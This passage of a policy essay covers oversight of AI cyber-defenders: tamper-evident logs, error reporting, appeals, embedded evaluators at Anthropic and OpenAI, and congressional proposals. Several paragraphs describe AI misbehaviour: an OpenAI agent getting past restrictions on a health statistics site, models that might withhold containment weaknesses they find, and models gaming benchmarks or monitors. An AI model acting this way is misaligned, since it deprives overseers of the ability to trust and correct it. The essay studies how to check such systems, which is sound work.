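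Emergency powers tend to become routine, as happened with the FBI's "exigent letters". Overseers should therefore count emergency actions separately and suspend the emergency exception if the number passes a fixed limit. The exception should not cover deletion, because a review three days later cannot bring the data back. A threat to kill someone tonight is a harder case, because a company may have to call the police before any outsider can look at the evidence. A later review cannot undo an arrest, though it can correct the record and change the criteria.

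Reviewers can also start approving requests out of habit. They see mostly what the defender shows them, and if nearly every request is sound, they will stop reading carefully. An auditor could occasionally insert a fake request that breaks the rules and record whether the reviewers refuse it. If they approve six out of ten such requests, the review delays the defender's work but gives the hospital very little protection.

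### Logs, published counts and compensation

Reviewers and auditors need records that the operator cannot quietly rewrite. A common method uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data and that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The fingerprint of log entry n is

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function, and each fingerprint depends on the one before it. If an administrator changes entry 500, every fingerprint from the 500th onwards changes. The overseer receives the latest fingerprint every few minutes and can later recalculate the chain to check whether it still matches the fingerprints received.

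This lets an overseer detect tampering without holding any patient's data, which matters because overseers are targets themselves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models. In May, others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near misses. An organisation that kept full logs from every major AI company would attract far more determined attackers.

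Fingerprints cannot restore a log that the operator has deleted, so encrypted records of the most serious interventions should also go to a separate custodian. Fingerprints also cannot reveal an action that the software never recorded, and the FBI's participants filter left no log entry. Overseers therefore have to carry out test actions themselves and check that each one appears in the log.

The operator should publish how often the defender intervened and how often it was wrong, within the limits that secrecy requires. The reported error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. Suppose a defender blocks 2,000 accounts in a year, 20 of the owners appeal and 15 win. The operator could report 15 errors, a rate of 0.75%. An auditor who examines 200 of the blocked accounts at random might find that 30 were harmless, which suggests about 300 errors in total. Most of the other wrongly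 blocked owners would have given up or never learned why their accounts had stopped working. Operators should publish the auditor's estimate beside their own count, and break both down by purpose so that results on petty offences do not obscure poor results on serious ones.

People wrongly affected by an AI defender's decision need a way to get it reversed. Someone other than the original reviewer should hear the appeal and have access to the evidence, even when the person appealing cannot see it. An appeal over a suspended account might need an answer within a day. Attackers will appeal too, partly to learn how the defender detected them, so the answer may have to be limited to the decision and the rule that applied. This is frustrating for an innocent person, but better than getting no answer.

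When a review finds that the defender shut down a system by mistake, the operator could automatically pay a fixed sum for each hour of lost service, without a lawsuit. The log already shows which systems were shut down, and larger losses could be left to insurance or the courts. The payments would have to be large enough to matter to the operator, who could otherwise pay them and keep using careless thresholds. There should also be penalties for missed attacks. No payment fully repairs the harm from a mistaken police report, so there is good reason to require approval before the defender files one.

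### METR's access at Anthropic

AI companies have recently begun to let outsiders see much more of their work. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with employee-like access to an AI company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving such access to a team from METR. The company had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

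EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person METR team works in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use Anthropic's internal tools. Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require certain redactions but cannot veto publication.

METR's early work shows how access to private material can add to what a company publishes. Anthropic said in its public report in August that AI had sped up its own research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR was able to read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded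 two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording sounded more certain than the private wording, though it was not false.

The difference mattered because the factor of two was connected to a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outside reviewer that had read the internal evidence could now say this publicly.

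In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers could not check it. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, reveal that redactions had occurred, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

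Anthropic could veto publication of an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), or redact anything in it, but it redacted nothing. That review relied only on the internal version of one report. Anthropic had less power over the later assessment but redacted more of it, probably because the assessment drew on far more confidential data. Deeper access can therefore leave the overseer better informed while the public sees a smaller share of the reasons for its conclusions.

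*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, lacks real independence and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but a financial auditor with similar ties might have to step aside.

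Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the supervisors that banking regulators place inside banks as a precedent. METR has similar access but lacks their authority. A bank examiner reports to a regulator that can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, and the bank cannot remove the examiner. METR can publish a worrying finding, but it relies on others with the power to act on it.

### OpenAI's four assessors

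A month later OpenAI reached narrower agreements with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the terms of its pilot with OpenAI in unusual detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, on the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking in its models. OpenAI approves the participating staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refuses. Transluce accepts no payment and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

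The agreement also prevents Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those may be the company's most capable models and the ones outsiders know least about. Transluce will send its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes to it. The committee has some influence, but it is part of the same organisation.

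Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, has more time. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a four-month pilot in which a team of six will work with OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

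This rule may protect employees from careless quotation, and it makes published facts more reliable, but it could also exclude the leads an inquiry most needs. Investigators in the 1970s uncovered several abuses after someone mentioned something that no official document had disclosed.

OpenAI can also request delays before publication. A delay is reasonable if a report would reveal a weakness that attackers could exploit before the company fixed it, but much less so if a critical report would merely come out just before a product launch. A maximum delay, after which the assessor can publish everything except the details of the weakness, would limit delays around launches without helping attackers.

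Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged on 12 September. He sees Goodfire's part as much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. METR has more freedom. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and can set its own priorities within that run.

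METR has stress-tested OpenAI's monitors, and the two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of them. This arrangement comes closest to outside oversight of an AI defender. But the initial assessments at OpenAI concern models during training and internal use. They can show whether a monitor misses dangerous behaviour by a model, but do not cover whether the company's monitoring of its customers has spread to new purposes. No embedded assessor checks for false alerts about people like the nurse who drafts a complaint.

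Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. One remedy would be to make a company's next step depend on the evaluators' work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* accepts that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. If an outside assessor had to sign that documentation, the assessor could stop a run by refusing. For now, the company both writes the documentation and decides whether it is good enough.

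### Proposals before Congress

Only legislation could give assessors powers that a company cannot withdraw. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers to join a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying their most advanced models, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. It would create the power to stop a deployment, which METR lacks. But the bill deals with dangerous models, and testing a model before release would not reveal what an operator later tells it to look for. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

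Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) that legislators should look beyond releases and that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors. AI defenders often fall into this category, because a company can run one on its own network for years without releasing anything. The proposal would also address the gap left by Transluce's agreement. Toh's *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (2026) calls on the government to examine systemic failures with a view to meaningful regulation, which would extend an inquiry beyond identifying which agent misbehaved.

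Common Dreams' *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* (2026), an opinion piece, favours enforceable limits on agents' authority, mandatory incident reporting and independent evaluation before deployment. The limits on authority would come close to a closed list with legal force. The case for mandatory reporting is strong. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June 2026, and that the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records, but the Australian government had no chance to check for itself in the meantime. A reporting duty should also apply when an AI defender wrongly shuts something down.

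Congress would need people who understand the reports. Moran's *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026) calls for Congress to rebuild the in-house technology office it closed in 1995. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a joint committee of both houses, mainly to deal with AI that automates AI research. Such a committee could investigate AI companies as the Church Committee investigated the FBI, provided it could demand documents and publish its findings without the president's consent. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that senators at a 30 September hearing also asked how the law could hold developers liable for what rogue agents do. The same law could naturally cover liability for AI defenders that hit the wrong target.

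### Attackers who obey no law

A harder objection is that attackers can ignore all these rules. A criminal's AI agent does not wait for approval, keep accurate logs or compensate anyone, so a defender that does all three might seem certain to lose.

Most of the rules barely slow a defender during an attack. Logging takes a fraction of a second, and counts, appeals and compensation come afterwards. On its owner's network, a defender can block connections and isolate machines as fast as its software allows. The rules restrict it mainly when it tries to delete something or enter someone else's computer.

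Restrictions put a defender at a disadvantage when an attacker works from a hacked server in another country. The defender must ask the server's owner or the police for help instead of breaking in, and some attacks will succeed during the delay. Supporters of oversight should admit this, because people will eventually be hurt by an attack that a less restricted defender might have stopped.

An unrestricted defender would hurt people, and an attacker could provoke it into doing so. The server that appears to be attacking a hospital often belongs to another victim, perhaps a school or a second hospital, which would be harmed if the defender destroyed whatever seemed to be attacking it. Lawful defenders can also get help that criminals cannot, as the FBI did from French police in the PlugX operation. Foreign governments would be less willing to help a service that broke into their networks at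 will.

Lawmakers can reduce the disadvantage by speeding up the lawful pursuit of attackers, as the Dutch have done for certain state-backed hackers. Approval to pursue a particular attacker for a few days, using only reversible steps, would suit an AI defender better than requiring a warrant for every machine or no warrant at all.

### Overseers who need AI themselves

People cannot review everything an AI defender does, so its overseers will need AI too. Someone then has to check the overseers' AI, and it is not obvious where the checking ends. METR faced this problem when it used AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the transcripts of the Hugging Face incident.

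Adding AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose a defender's own reviewer misses 10% of improper interventions and the overseer's AI also misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 1%. If the overseer's AI misses half of the cases that the first reviewer missed, both miss 5%, and if it is a copy of the same model, the figure may be close to 10%. Overseers should therefore use models from another developer and measure how often both reviewers miss the same cases, instead of assuming their mistakes are independent.

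The overseer's AI also needs far fewer permissions than the defender, because it can read logs and write reports without being able to lock accounts or stop machines. Its mistakes may mislead an investigator, but they cannot directly shut down a hospital ward, so each further layer of checking can be less dangerous than the one below it. It will still hold sensitive information, which is a reason to give it only samples of the logs when those are enough.

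Checking a reported weakness can be easier than finding one. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to search for weaknesses in the systems that contain its models during training. When a model reports a way out, engineers can repeat the test to see whether it works, without relying on the model's judgement. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the containment may be sound, or the model may have searched badly or withheld what it found.

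When an AI that reviews a defender's logs reports no problems, overseers can partly check its reliability by planting cases whose answers they know. If they hide 300 improper interventions in the logs and the AI finds every one, its miss rate for cases like those is probably below 1%, because a system that missed 1% would find all 300 only about 5% of the time. People can plant the cases and count the results without reading millions of pages. They should also read a random sample of the logs themselves, chosen without the AI's help.

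Performance on planted examples may not predict performance on other cases, because a new form of misuse may look like none of them and a model may have learned to do well on tests in particular. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and can't easily tell whether training has merely taught models to game the existing benchmarks. Cotra worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it, and wants companies to publish their evidence so that other researchers can judge it. Heavy redaction makes the evidence much harder to judge, even when the assessor is honest and the company has good reasons for secrecy.
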